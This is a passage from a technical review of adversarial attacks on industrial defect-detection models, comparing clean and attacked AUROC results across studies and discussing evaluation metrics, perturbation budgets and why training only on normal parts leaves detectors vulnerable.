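| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance, CIFAR-10 | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| Vision transformer, class probability, CIFAR-10 | 97.5 | 44.8 | 17.2 | 0.2 |
| ATOM, CIFAR-100 | 92.5 | 8.9 | 72.8 | 8.5 |

The detectors in the first two rows differ in how they compute a score from the network's output. Both are nearly perfect on unaltered images and useless under a two-sided attack. The attacker does more damage to the Mahalanobis distance detector by making normal images look like outliers, and to the class probability detector by making outliers look normal. In a factory, the first attack would mainly cause false alarms and the second would mainly let defects through, though the numbers would depend on the threshold.

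ATOM is a defence designed only for attacks on outliers. Its AUROC is 72.8% under those attacks but 8.9% when the normal images are attacked instead, so testing only attacks on outliers would overstate its robustness.

One-sided tests are still useful if they match the attacker's goal. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) studies software that looks for malicious messages on a car's internal network. The attacker alters only the malicious messages, which can't change the false alarms on ordinary traffic, so the paper mainly reports the share of malicious messages that the software still catches. A test of whether a supplier could slip cracked castings past inspection could likewise report the share of cracked castings that the detector still catches.

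### Errors at the factory's threshold

Three of the attacks on the eight parts give an AUROC of 50%, yet they would have very different effects on a production line. The first makes the detector pass every part, and the second makes it reject every part. The third makes it pass half the defective parts and reject half the good ones. A manager who saw only the AUROC could not tell which of these had happened.

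AUROC does not take into account the detector's threshold, which affects how many defects are missed and how many false alarms occur. The factory chooses the threshold in advance, using unaltered images, and it stays the same when an attack begins. At that fixed threshold, missed defects depend only on the scores of defective parts and false alarms only on the scores of normal parts, whereas AUROC depends on both sets of scores.

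Even without an attack, detectors with similar AUROCs can have different error rates. Baitieva and colleagues measure PG2, the percentage of good parts that pass when the threshold lets 2% of defective parts through. On VAD, a dataset of 5,000 images of one real product, PatchCore has an AUROC of 88.0% and a PG2 of 16.5%, while a detector called MMR has an AUROC of 87.6% and a PG2 of 27.6%.

FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of defects. Recomputing a measure like this on attacked images also moves the threshold, so the result needs careful reading. For Transformaly, a detector built on a pretrained vision transformer, Mirzaei and colleagues report that FPR95 on MVTec AD rises from 41.6% to 99.7% under attack. No threshold could therefore catch nearly all the attacked defects without also rejecting nearly all the attacked good parts. But FPR95 recomputed this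 way doesn't give the error rates at the threshold the factory already uses. To find those, the tester has to set the threshold on clean images and apply it unchanged to the attacked ones.

A factory with few or no defective images can set the threshold from normal images alone, for example by accepting a false-alarm rate of 1%. *AUPIMO* (2024), which proposes a measure for heat maps, likewise sets its limits from normal images only, to avoid favouring kinds of defect that are easy to detect. The images used to set the threshold should be separate from the test images.

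### Why reversing the scores does not help

A detector with an AUROC of 0% under attack separates the two groups perfectly, but in reverse order. The factory could not fix this by flipping the detector's decisions and rejecting the parts with low scores, because unaltered images still rank in the right order. In the eight-part example, a flipped detector would pass all the defective parts and reject all the good ones without any attack.

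If the factory reversed the score, the attacker could adapt by reversing the sign of the objective, because PGD needs only the gradient of the score. Reversing the score would work only for images that the factory knew someone had prepared against the original detector, and a factory that could recognise those images could set them aside for a person to check.

The perfect separation at 0% also owes a lot to the true labels, which the standard test gives the attacker.

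### When only some images are altered

Attacked AUROC normally assumes that the attacker alters every test image. Suppose the attacker alters only a random 1% of the images in each group of the eight-part example, shifting each score by 0.20. On average, the detector correctly ranks 100% of pairs with no altered image, 50% of pairs with one and 0% of pairs with two. The expected AUROC is therefore 99%, even though the detector misclassifies every altered part.

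The AUROC of an attacked detector measures how well the detector ranks images that the attacker has already altered. How many images an attacker could alter depends on the production line, so an AUROC of 0% doesn't mean that a factory under attack would misjudge all its parts.

### Averages and small test sets

Published figures are usually averages over product categories, and results can vary widely between categories. Mirzaei and colleagues' defended detector, COBRA, averages 75.1% AUROC under attack on MVTec AD, but ranges from 99.5% for grids to 36.4% for screws. Khan and Krawczyk report an average of 76.2% for their defended detector with four reference images, but 99.9% for leather and 24.1% for screws. A screw manufacturer who relied on either average would greatly overestimate the detector's protection against attacks.

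Results for single categories can also reveal mistakes. COBRA's AUROC for carpets rises from 60.7% on clean images to 84.9% under attack. A sound two-sided attack can't raise the AUROC of a detector with fixed scores, because the attacker can leave an image unaltered if no change helps. The attack evidently failed on carpets, or one of the figures is wrong. Replacing 84.9% with 60.7% would lower COBRA's average by 1.6 percentage points, to 73.5%.

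Small test sets add uncertainty. With 12 normal toothbrushes, the AUROC falls by 8.3 points if one normal image goes from the lowest anomaly score to the highest. A detector that raises no false alarms on those 12 images could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 22%, at the 95% confidence level. In few-shot detectors, the result also depends on the choice of reference images. For hazelnuts, Khan and Krawczyk's attacked AUROC averages 54.0% over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 16.6 points. For the average over all categories, the standard deviation is only 1.9 points.

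### Heat maps and per-region overlap

Researchers often judge a heat map by its pixel-level AUROC, which compares the scores of defective and normal pixels. This metric tends to overstate how well the heat map locates defects, because defects are small. Rafiei and colleagues found that normal pixels make up 88% to 99.75% of the test pixels, depending on the MVTec AD category.

Pixel-level AUROC can be high despite a large false patch, because the patch can be a tiny share of all the normal pixels. *MIAD* (2022), which introduces a dataset for maintenance inspection, gives a different reason, arguing that pixel-level AUROC can exceed 99% if a detector marks every pixel as normal. That is true of accuracy, the share of pixels labelled correctly, but not of AUROC, which is 50% for a map with the same score everywhere.

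Suppose a scratch covers 655 pixels, or 1%, of a 256 by 256 image, and the detector scores 2,000 normal pixels around the scratch higher than the scratch itself and all other normal pixels lower. Those 2,000 pixels are only 3.1% of the normal pixels, so the AUROC is still 96.9%. But at a threshold low enough to mark the whole scratch, three quarters of the marked area would be sound material.

Pixel-level AUROC also gives large defects more weight. If a test set contains one dent of 5,000 pixels and ten scratches of 50 pixels each, a detector can miss all ten scratches and still find 91% of the defective pixels.

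Per-region overlap (PRO) corrects this second problem by giving every defective region equal weight. As *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Localization in Industrial Images* (2022) explains, the tester first applies a threshold t to the heat map, then measures how much of each connected defective region the marked area covers. PRO is the average over all K regions:

PRO(t) = (1/K) · Σ |Cₖ ∩ Pₜ| / |Cₖ|

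Here Cₖ is the set of pixels in region k, Pₜ is the set of pixels marked at threshold t, and the bars denote the number of pixels in a set. To avoid depending on one threshold, testers plot PRO against the share of normal pixels marked by mistake. They usually take the area under this curve up to a share of 30% and divide it by 0.3. The result is properly called AUPRO, though many papers call it PRO.

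AUPRO and AUROC aren't directly comparable, because a random heat map scores 15% AUPRO with the usual 30% limit on the false positive rate, but 50% AUROC. When Khan and Krawczyk attacked the undefended detector, which was given four reference images, PRO fell from 92.4% to 11.3% on MVTec AD and from 92.5% to 20.7% on VisA. If they used the usual limit, the attacked detector did slightly worse than a random heat map on MVTec AD and slightly better on VisA.

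Researchers disagree about how far AUPRO solves the problem. *A Structured Benchmark for Text-Guided Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses it as the main measure of localisation because it removes the advantage of large regions. Rafiei and colleagues compared eleven detectors and found that nearly all of them had similarly high scores on AUPRO, as they did on pixel-level AUROC. They prefer measures based on precision, the share of marked pixels that are defective. The scratch example supports their view. Its AUPRO of 89.7% is lower than its AUROC but still high for a map in which three quarters of the marked area is not defective.

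A detector can produce a good heat map and still misjudge whole parts. Under attack, Khan and Krawczyk's defended detector has a pixel-level AUROC of 88.6% and a PRO of 61.9% on screws, but an image-level AUROC of 24.1%. The image score depends on only the highest 1% of patch distances, so a few false patches on a normal screw can reverse the ranking of images while barely affecting the pixel-level AUROC.

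### What a test report should contain

A useful report gives AUROC for clean images, for attacks on only the normal images, for attacks on only the defective images, and for attacks on both. With each AUROC, it should give the rates of missed defects and false alarms at the threshold the factory uses, and explain how the factory chose that threshold. It should also include the number of normal and defective images and the results for each product category. For a detector that produces a heat map, the report should add AUPRO and a measure based on precision.

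An evaluation should also cover several perturbation budgets, because AUROC can't fall below 0%. Cao and colleagues' five toothbrush results are identical, so they don't indicate which detector is most robust. Mirzaei and colleagues' results for COBRA on MVTec AD are more informative because they cover several budgets, with AUROC falling from 56.1% at 4/255 to 49.5% at 5/255 and 34.2% at 8/255.

The one-sided AUROCs require no extra attack runs if the detector scores each image independently. The tester records each image's clean and attacked scores once, then combines the clean scores of normal images with the attacked scores of defective images, or the reverse. Publishing these scores would also let a factory calculate the error rates at its own threshold.

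## How far standard detectors fall under attack

Four studies have run PGD against undefended industrial detectors. Together they cover 17 detectors on MVTec AD under l-infinity attacks, and 15 of the 17 end with an AUROC below 15%. Most of those 15 had AUROCs above 95% on clean images. The exact figures depend on the attack design, which differs considerably between studies.

### The four test designs

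Cao and colleagues attacked five established detectors (SPADE, CFA, CFLOW-AD, FastFlow and OCR-GAN) with an l-infinity budget of 2/255, then repeated the MVTec AD test with an l2 budget of 0.2. OCR-GAN redraws the image and uses a second network to help compare the copy with the original. Cao and colleagues also tested AnoDDPM, a diffusion-based detector from medical imaging, in a version that restores the image in a single step. The paper doesn't give the number of PGD steps.

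Mirzaei and colleagues used the same l-infinity budget of 2/255 but far more computation, with 1,000 steps from each of 10 random starts. Their targets included PatchCore, DRAEM, Transformaly, ReContrast, in which one network learns to reproduce another's features, and CSI, which treats rotated copies of normal images as artificial anomalies. In a separate experiment, they trained their own detector, COBRA, on artificial defects without the adversarial training that normally defends it.

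Nafez and colleagues allowed a change four times as large, 8/255, and also ran 1,000 steps. They tested seven undefended detectors on whole images and ten on heat maps, using six datasets of products and textures and two of medical scans. The detectors included the recent GeneralAD and GLAD. GeneralAD trains a discriminator on altered features, as SimpleNet does, but takes them from a vision transformer. GLAD rebuilds the image with a diffusion model.

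Khan and Krawczyk studied an AnomalyDINO-type detector with a frozen DINOv2 extractor and one to eight normal reference images. Their budget was also 8/255, but they ran only 20 steps and took gradients from DistanceProbe, their substitute for the memory-bank search. They ran every test with three random seeds and reported the spread.

All four attacks are two-sided, so AUROC can fall well below 50%.

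### Image-level results

Each cell below gives the clean AUROC and then the attacked AUROC, in per cent, averaged over a dataset's product categories. A dash means the study gives no figure for that combination.

| Detector | Study | Norm and budget | Steps | MVTec AD | VisA | BTAD | MPDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCR-GAN | Cao and colleagues | l-infinity, 2/255 | not given | 87.8 → 0 | – | – | – |
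| SPADE | Cao and colleagues | l-infinity, 2/255 | not given | 85.4 → 0 | 83.8 → 0 | 90.5 → 0 | – |
| CFLOW-AD | Cao and colleagues | l-infinity, 2/255 | not given | 96.0 → 0 | 87.4 → 0 | 93.7 → 1.1 | – |
| FastFlow | Cao and colleagues | l-infinity, 2/255 | not given | 98.5 → 2.3 | 89.5 → 0.2 | 92.8 → 11.7 | – |
| CFA | Cao and colleagues | l-infinity, 2/255 | not given | 99.2 → 0.2 | 90.2 → 0.7 | 94.3 → 15.2 | – |
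| AnoDDPM, one-step | Cao and colleagues | l-infinity, 2/255 | not given | 83.2 → 35.3 | – | – | – |
| OCR-GAN | Cao and colleagues | l2, 0.2 | not given | 87.8 → 3.7 | – | – | – |
| SPADE | Cao and colleagues | l2, 0.2 | not given | 85.4 → 7.6 | – | – | – |
| CFLOW-AD | Cao and colleagues | l2, 0.2 | not given | 96.0 → 10.3 | – | – | – |
| FastFlow | Cao and colleagues | l2, 0.2 | not given | 98.5 → 9.9 | – | – | – |
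| CFA | Cao and colleagues | l2, 0.2 | not given | 99.2 → 43.9 | – | – | – |
| CSI | Mirzaei and colleagues | l-infinity, 2/255 | 1,000 × 10 starts | 63.8 → 4.6 | 62.5 → 0.3 | – | – |
| Transformaly | Mirzaei and colleagues | l-infinity, 2/255 | 1,000 × 10 starts | 88.5 → 2.2 | 85.5 → 0 | – | – |
| PatchCore | Mirzaei and colleagues | l-infinity, 2/255 | 1,000 × 10 starts | 99.1 → 7.2 | 95.1 → 2.7 | – | – |
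| ReContrast | Mirzaei and colleagues | l-infinity, 2/255 | 1,000 × 10 starts | 99.5 → 6.1 | – | – | – |
| DRAEM | Mirzaei and colleagues | l-infinity, 2/255 | 1,000 × 10 starts | 98.0 → 1.3 | – | – | – |
| COBRA without adversarial training | Mirzaei and colleagues | l-infinity, 2/255 | 1,000 × 10 starts | 95.2 → 5.8 | 78.1 → 2.3 | – | – |
| PatchCore | Nafez and colleagues | l-infinity, 8/255 | 1,000 | 99.1 → 3.9 | 95.1 → 1.7 | 96.9 → 2.4 | 91.3 → 6.8 |
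| ReContrast | Nafez and colleagues | l-infinity, 8/255 | 1,000 | 99.5 → 0 | 97.5 → 6.7 | 95.7 → 2.1 | 94.5 → 4.5 |
| DRAEM | Nafez and colleagues | l-infinity, 8/255 | 1,000 | 98.0 → 5.1 | 88.7 → 3.8 | 87.1 → 4.9 | 94.3 → 2.8 |
| SimpleNet | Nafez and colleagues | l-infinity, 8/255 | 1,000 | 99.6 → 2.3 | 96.2 → 0.2 | 95.1 → 4.6 | 96.6 → 7.0 |
| GLASS | Nafez and colleagues | l-infinity, 8/255 | 1,000 | 99.9 → 6.7 | 98.8 → 7.2 | 97.4 → 8.3 | 99.6 → 9.1 |
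| GLAD | Nafez and colleagues | l-infinity, 8/255 | 1,000 | 99.3 → 11.8 | 99.5 → 8.6 | 98.5 → 7.6 | 97.5 → 9.7 |
| GeneralAD | Nafez and colleagues | l-infinity, 8/255 | 1,000 | 99.2 → 13.7 | 95.9 → 14.5 | 97.0 → 10.9 | 98.0 → 12.8 |
| AnomalyDINO type, 4 reference images | Khan and Krawczyk | l-infinity, 8/255 | 20 | 97.5 → 25.8 | 91.2 → 24.9 | – | 78.7 → 32.1 |

The differences among the low figures matter little in practice. A detector with an attacked AUROC of 7% ranks 93% of pairs of normal and defective images in the wrong order, so under attack it is as unusable in a factory as one at 0%.

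The failure is also nearly uniform across products. Under the l-infinity attack of Cao and colleagues, OCR-GAN, SPADE and CFLOW-AD score 0% in all 15 MVTec AD categories. FastFlow scores 0% in ten, and its average comes mostly from zippers (17.5%) and capsules (8.9%). FastFlow's printed category scores average 2.7% under attack, but the paper's summary row gives 2.3%. In the tests by Nafez and colleagues, the highest AUROC of any undefended detector under attack, across all eight datasets, is 16.3%, for GeneralAD on synthetic textures.

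CFA's average of 15.2% on BTAD is unusually high almost entirely because of one of the three products, on which it scores 43.2%, still worse than guessing. It scores 2.2% and 0.1% on the other two. Cao and colleagues attacked CFA on 30 products across the three benchmarks, and all the others ended at 2.4% or less. It is therefore more likely that PGD got stuck on this one product than that CFA protects it. Running more steps or random starts on that product would settle the question.

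AnoDDPM's AUROC under attack is 35.3% overall, but it ranges from 81.6% for grids and 81.2% for bottles down to 0.3% for screws. The overall figure may overstate AnoDDPM's resistance, because the detector adds random noise to the image before restoring it, and the ordinary PGD attack used in this comparison doesn't average the gradient over that noise. Cao and colleagues did try an averaging attack, but only on their own detector. When they replaced AnoDDPM's maximum pixel error with their own multi-scale score, its attacked AUROC fell to 23.1%, while its clean AUROC rose slightly, to 84.0%.

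COBRA without adversarial training, DRAEM and GLASS were all trained on artificial defects, yet all three score below 7% on MVTec AD under attack. Artificial defects in the training set therefore don't protect a detector by themselves.

### What a small l2 budget reveals

Under the l-infinity attack, the five detectors that Cao and colleagues compared all score too close to zero to rank. Under the l2 attack, the scores spread out, from 3.7% for OCR-GAN to 43.9% for CFA, mainly because the l2 budget allows much smaller perturbations.

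Four of the five detectors still fall to about 10% or lower under these tiny perturbations. Cao and colleagues don't report results after rounding to whole grey levels, and rounding could matter much more here than in the l-infinity test.

CFA's average hides large differences between products:

| Product | Clean AUROC of CFA | Under l2 attack, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leather | 100 | 77.6 |
| Bottle | 100 | 74.6 |
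| Cable | 99.8 | 69.5 |
| Metal nut | 100 | 14.3 |
| Pill | 98.0 | 3.3 |
| Capsule | 97.0 | 1.7 |
| Screw | 95.5 | 0 |

CFA has its lowest clean AUROCs on pills, capsules and screws, and its AUROC also falls furthest on these three categories. This is consistent with how AUROC works. If the scores of normal and defective parts already overlap a little, an attacker can reverse their order with smaller changes to the scores. But overlap can't fully explain the drops, because CFA separates metal nuts perfectly on clean images and its AUROC still falls to 14.3% under attack. A clean AUROC of 100% means that the two groups' scores don't overlap, but it doesn't measure how wide the gap between them is.

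Some detectors score higher under attack on surface textures than on objects. CFA averages 65.4% on the five textures and 33.2% on the ten objects, and SPADE averages 20.9% and 0.9%. CFLOW-AD shows almost no difference. The cause can't be determined from these averages because the two groups of products differ in too many ways.

These are the only l2 results in the table for undefended detectors. Mirzaei et al. and Nafez et al. ran their l2 tests on their own defended detectors.

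### AUROC as the budget grows

Both studies that used 1,000 steps tested PatchCore, ReContrast and DRAEM, so each detector has results at two perturbation budgets. PatchCore's AUROC on MVTec AD falls from 99.1% without an attack to 7.2% at 2/255 and 3.9% at 8/255. ReContrast's falls from 99.5% to 6.1% and then to 0%. Almost all of the drop occurs by 2/255 (two grey levels).

The budgets that matter most for an undefended detector are smaller than those researchers usually test. Because image files store whole grey levels, the only smaller l-infinity budget possible in an attack on actual files is 1/255, and tests should include it. The detailed budget curves in these papers are for defended detectors, which lose accuracy much more gradually. COBRA with adversarial training, for example, still has an AUROC of 81.6% at 1/255.

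DRAEM's AUROC is unexpectedly lower under the smaller attack budget. Mirzaei and colleagues reduce it to 1.3% with a budget of 2/255, while Nafez and colleagues reduce it only to 5.1% with 8/255. Both papers report a clean AUROC of 98.0%, so a difference in clean accuracy doesn't explain the gap. Every perturbation that fits within 2/255 also fits within 8/255, so an attacker with the larger budget can always do at least as well against the same trained detector. Either the 8/255 attack missed perturbations it could have used, or the two groups attacked slightly different versions of DRAEM. The smaller-budget study used 10 random starts, which may have made its attack more effective.

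A detector's published AUROC under attack reflects only the attack that was used, and a stronger attack within the same perturbation budget could lower it further. When two studies report different figures for the same model and budget, the lower one is the better estimate of the worst case.

More attack steps don't guarantee a lower figure across papers either. SPADE falls to 0% at 2/255, while GeneralAD keeps 13.7% after 1,000 steps at 8/255. GeneralAD may be somewhat harder to fool, but it and GLAD are also more complicated to attack than SPADE. A comparison between papers therefore can't show whether a higher figure is due to a stronger detector or a weaker attack.

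Mirzaei and colleagues also provide some evidence that PGD can understate how vulnerable a detector is. On six datasets of everyday images, clothing and digits, they attacked several undefended detectors with an adapted version of AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. PatchCore's AUROC was lower than under 1,000-step PGD on all six, for example 2.8% instead of 5.5% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. At least part of the AUROC that PatchCore keeps under PGD is therefore due to the weakness of the attack. For DeepSVDD, an older detector, PGD was the more damaging attack on all six datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD reduced its AUROC to 7.9% and AutoAttack only to 48.1%, so a well-regarded combination of attacks can still do worse than plain PGD. Running both and keeping the more damaging result for each image takes little extra effort.

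### Detectors with few reference images

The AnomalyDINO-type detector keeps more than most others, with 25.8% on MVTec AD at 8/255. PatchCore, another memory-bank detector, keeps 3.9% at the same budget. The attacks were very different, so the newer feature extractor may not explain the gap. Khan and Krawczyk attacked the AnomalyDINO-type detector with 20 steps, using gradients from an approximation of the score, while Nafez and colleagues attacked PatchCore with 1,000 steps. Khan and Krawczyk's attack also raises the scores of defect-free areas in defective images, which can work against lowering the score of the whole image. A direct attack on the image-level score with many more steps would show how much of the difference remains.

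Going from one reference image to eight raises the attacked AUROC by only three or four points:

| Dataset | Condition | 1 image | 2 images | 4 images | 8 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | Clean | 96.5 | 96.7 | 97.5 | 98.0 |
| MVTec AD | Attacked | 20.8 | 23.9 | 25.8 | 23.5 |
| VisA | Clean | 85.7 | 88.3 | 91.2 | 92.5 |
| VisA | Attacked | 21.2 | 22.6 | 24.9 | 24.4 |
| MPDD | Clean | 74.8 | 77.8 | 78.7 | 81.9 |
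| MPDD | Attacked | 30.1 | 32.6 | 32.1 | 34.1 |

On MVTec AD, the scores under attack differ by at most five points, and their standard deviations over the three seeds are between two and three points. The score is also higher with four images than with eight. A factory that photographs more good parts for the memory bank will get a better detector, but that alone is unlikely to protect it much against attacks.

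### Heat maps

Attacks that target localisation are just as effective. Nafez and colleagues tested ten undefended detectors on MVTec AD, all with clean pixel-level AUROCs of at least 97.3%. The attack reduced these to between 2.8% (ReConPatch, a memory-bank detector) and 15.3% (GLAD). PatchCore fell from 98.1% to 4.2%. At AUROCs this low, sound material almost always scores higher than the defect in the anomaly map, so a worker who followed the map would look in the wrong place.

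One of the ten, MuSc, needs no set of normal images because it scores a batch of unlabelled images by comparing them with one another. Its score fell from 97.3% to 4.6% under attack. Across all eight datasets, the highest pixel-level AUROC for any undefended detector under attack was 18.3%, from GeneralAD on head scans.

Khan and Krawczyk measured localisation by per-region overlap (PRO). With four reference images, the attack lowered PRO on MPDD from 90.5% to 5.9%, a larger drop than on MVTec AD or VisA. They state that PRO under attack is below 18% on every dataset, but their results for VisA range from 17.2% to 20.7%.

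MPDD has the worst heat maps under attack but the best image-level AUROC, at 32.1%. This is probably because the attack is designed to make defect-free areas score higher than defective ones, which ruins the heat map but changes the image-level score only as a side effect.

### Clean accuracy is a poor guide

On MVTec AD, the most accurate detector on clean images is not the most robust to attack. Of the seven detectors in the study by Nafez and colleagues, GLASS has the highest clean AUROC, 99.9%, but falls to 6.7% under attack. GeneralAD has one of the lower clean AUROCs, 99.2%, but its attacked AUROC is twice that of GLASS. ReContrast falls from 99.5% on clean images to 0% on attacked ones. Among the detectors that Mirzaei and colleagues tested, CSI is barely useful on clean images, with an AUROC of 63.8%, but its attacked AUROC is higher than DRAEM's.

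The other datasets complicate this. A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Between the clean and attacked AUROCs of the same seven detectors, it works out as follows:

| Dataset | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| MVTec AD | −0.18 |
| VisA | 0.43 |
| BTAD | 0.54 |
| MPDD | 0.79 |

With only seven detectors, even 0.79 is borderline evidence of a real relationship. Much of the agreement comes from GeneralAD, GLAD and GLASS, which rank in the top three under attack on all four datasets and are usually among the most accurate on clean images. In the l2 results of Cao and colleagues, accuracy under attack also follows clean accuracy fairly closely, and CFA ranks first on both. Better separation on clean images may provide some resistance to very small perturbations.

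Choosing a detector for its accuracy on clean images gives too little protection to matter at the usual l-infinity budgets. On MPDD, where the ranking of detectors by clean accuracy best matches their ranking under attack, AUROC under attack ranges from 2.8% to 12.8%. Even the most accurate detector ranks about nine in ten pairs of normal and defective images in the wrong order.

### Attackers without gradients, and detectors that use text

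All of these are white-box attacks, and their results give no indication of how much less damage an attacker with less access would do.

On the defended COBRA, the black-box attack by Mirzaei and colleagues did less than half as much damage as white-box PGD. That ratio is not a reliable guide for PatchCore or CFA. White-box PGD takes more than 90 points off those detectors with changes of at most two grey levels, so even a much weaker attack might reverse their rankings.

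Khan and Krawczyk's experiment resembles a transfer attack in that perturbations computed with the DistanceProbe also worked against the real memory bank. But the probe used the detector's own feature extractor and was trained on distances to the real memory bank, which an outsider would not have.

Khan and Krawczyk chose DINOv2 partly because it uses only images. WinCLIP and AnomalyCLIP rely on CLIP, which places images and text in the same feature space, and compare a photograph with written descriptions of normal and damaged objects. Text prompts would have made it harder to tell how much of a failure came from the visual features, and Khan and Krawczyk leave CLIP to future work. A detector that compares an image only with fixed text vectors is in one respect easier to attack than one that uses a memory bank, because it has no nearest neighbour that can change between steps. PGD can therefore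 follow the gradient of the score directly, without a DistanceProbe.

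## Why training only on normal parts leaves a detector exposed

Training only on normal parts makes a detector hard to protect, but it doesn't explain why a change of two grey levels can move an anomaly score so far, since image classifiers trained with full labels have the same weakness. Papers that propose attack-resistant detectors still usually attribute the collapse of AUROC under attack to normal-only training.

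### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a detector multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

A(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A 256 by 256 colour image has 196,608 values. If every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, changing a single value by 2/255 shifts the score by about 0.000008, which is negligible.

An l-infinity attacker changes every value by 2/255 and matches each change to the sign of its weight, so all the changes push the score the same way. The total shift is 2/255 times the sum of the weights' absolute values (196.6), or about 1.54. Random noise of the same strength also changes every value by 2/255, but up or down at random, so most of the changes cancel.

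| Change to the image | Shift in the score |
|---|---|
| l-infinity attack, budget 2/255 | 1.54 |
| l2 attack, budget 0.2 | 0.089 |
| Random noise of plus or minus 2/255 | about 0.0035 |

The attack shifts the score 443 times as far as typical noise does. This ratio is the square root of the number of values in the image, which is 196,608. This is why a detector can work well with a noisy camera and still fail under attack. The ratio grows with image size, so larger images favour the attacker. For a 32 by 32 image, with 3,072 values, it is only 55.

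Whether 1.54 is a large shift depends on how far a real defect moves the score. Suppose a scratch changes 1% of the values by 0.3 each, or about 77 grey levels, and every change raises the score. The scratch then adds 0.59. An attacker could lower the score by more than twice that amount without making a visible change. Dividing all the weights by ten would not help, because it would shrink the effects of the scratch and the attack by the same factor. A detector resists attack only if the gap between normal and defective scores is large compared with the shift an attacker can cause.

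Anyone testing a detector can add random noise within the attack's perturbation budget as a control. If the noise also sharply lowers the AUROC, the detector is too sensitive to ordinary image noise, which is a problem for the factory even without an attacker.

### Where real networks differ from the linear example

In a real network the weights are unequal, and this matters most for l2 attacks. Suppose 1% of the pixel values carry all the weight, at 0.1 each. The sum of the weights is the same as before, so the l-infinity attack still shifts the score by 1.54. The l2 attack now shifts it by 0.89, ten times as far as before, because the attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on the pixel values that affect the score. Uneven weights may be one reason most undefended detectors fail even at the small l2 budget of 0.2.

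In a real network, the effective weights also change with the image. The gradient that PGD computes gives these weights only for the current image, and its direction may change after each step. Multiplying the first gradient by the budget can therefore overestimate or underestimate the real shift. PGD usually needs many steps on a real network, whereas one step of the right size would be enough in the linear example.

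Finally, pixel values can't go below black or above white. If a fifth of an image is pure black background, the attacker would need to lower about half of the values there but can't, which reduces the shift by roughly a tenth.

Even so, when a network combines many thousands of pixel values into one number, an attacker can make a small change to each pixel so that the changes push that number in the same direction.

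### What the feature extractor passes on

Training on ImageNet rewards a feature extractor for features that identify the object in an unaltered photograph, but does not penalise features that change sharply when each pixel shifts by two grey levels. Fitting PatchCore on normal parts then leaves the extractor unchanged. The photographs of good parts determine which vectors go into the memory bank, but not how strongly a perturbation affects a test image's vector.

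Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *Killing It with Zero-Shot*, tested how much depends on the extractor. Their method, ZARND, describes each whole image by one vector from the last layers of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, and adds up the distances to the nearest normal images. They ran it once with an ordinary ImageNet extractor and once with an extractor that had learned from attacked ImageNet pictures. The scoring rule and the normal images stayed the same, and neither version saw a defect. The attack was PGD with 100 steps, and the figures are AUROC in per cent:

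| Dataset | l-infinity budget | Ordinary extractor, clean → attacked | Attack-resistant extractor, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 2/255 | 74.8 → 0.0 | 71.6 → 30.1 |
| Head-CT (brain scans) | 2/255 | 90.9 → 0.0 | 89.0 → 80.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday photographs) | 4/255 | 93.9 → 0.0 | 89.7 → 62.4 |

Changing the extractor alone raised the attacked AUROC on brain scans from zero to 80.1% and lowered the clean AUROC by about two points. This is the clearest evidence that a detector inherits much of its weakness from its extractor. The gain was smaller on factory parts, where the attacked AUROC of 30.1% is still worse than guessing. Part of the reason may be that one vector for a whole image leaves out the fine detail that separates a scratched part from a good one. ZARND's clean AUROC on MVTec AD is more than 20 points below PatchCore's, so it separated good parts from defective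 ones less well even before the attack.

### Why one bad patch is enough for a false alarm

PatchCore and many similar detectors score a part by its most anomalous patches, so an attacker can cause a false alarm by pushing any one normal patch over the threshold. If a perturbation has only a 1% chance of doing this to each of 784 patches, and the patches are treated as independent, the chance that at least one goes over is 99.96%. Hiding a defect requires keeping all of its patches under the threshold. If the defect covers 20 patches and the attacker can hide each with 90% probability, the chance of hiding all 20 is only 12%. Real patches overlap and influence one another, so these figures exaggerate the contrast, but a false alarm is still easier to cause than a missed defect.

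A small l2 budget also allows much larger changes to each pixel when the attack is confined to one patch than when it is spread over the whole image. A patch of 14 by 14 pixels has 588 colour values, and changing each by 2/255 gives an l2 length of 0.19. An attacker with the l2 budget of 0.2 can therefore make any change to a single patch that an attacker limited to 2/255 per colour value can make.

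Detectors that don't score an image by its worst patches can also fail. SPADE and ZARND both score it by a single vector for the whole image, and both fall to 0% on MVTec AD when they use an ordinary extractor.

### The missing-defects argument

The standard remedy for classifiers is adversarial training. At each step, the trainer runs PGD against the current network and then adjusts the network to give the right answer on the attacked images. In symbols, training looks for the network settings θ that solve

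min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where δ is a perturbation within the budget, y is the correct label and L measures the error. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training.

With only normal images, the label y is always "normal". Mirzaei et al. (COBRA) and Nafez et al. (PatchGuard) argue that this addresses only half of the problem. The network learns to keep the scores of attacked normal images low, but it is never trained on attacked defects, so nothing in training prevents an attacker from altering a defect image until the detector treats it as normal. Cao et al. make the same point about their own attempts at adversarial training.

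The objective can even reward a detector that finds no defects. A detector that gave every image the same low score would satisfy it perfectly, since no attack could raise the score of a normal part. Something else in the training has to keep the scores of defective parts high, and a normal-only method does this only indirectly.

The argument explains a practical difficulty, but it doesn't prove that a detector trained only on normal parts can't be robust. A detector could score a test image by its plain l2 distance, in pixel values, to the closest normal photograph. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation of length 0.2 can change this score by at most 0.2, whether the part is normal or defective, and the 2/255 attacker can change it by at most 3.48. The scratch in the linear example would add 13.3 to the distance between two otherwise identical images, so these attacks have little effect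 by comparison. However, this detector can't tell scratches from changes in lighting, because brightening the whole photograph by 13 grey levels gives a distance of about 22, more than the scratch does.

OCSDF, a method that limits how fast a network's output can change, has the same difficulty in practice. In tests by Mirzaei and colleagues, it reached only 58.7% on clean MVTec AD images and 7.0% under attack. Training on examples of defects helps because it teaches the network which differences to preserve while it learns to ignore the rest.

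### COBRA with and without artificial defects

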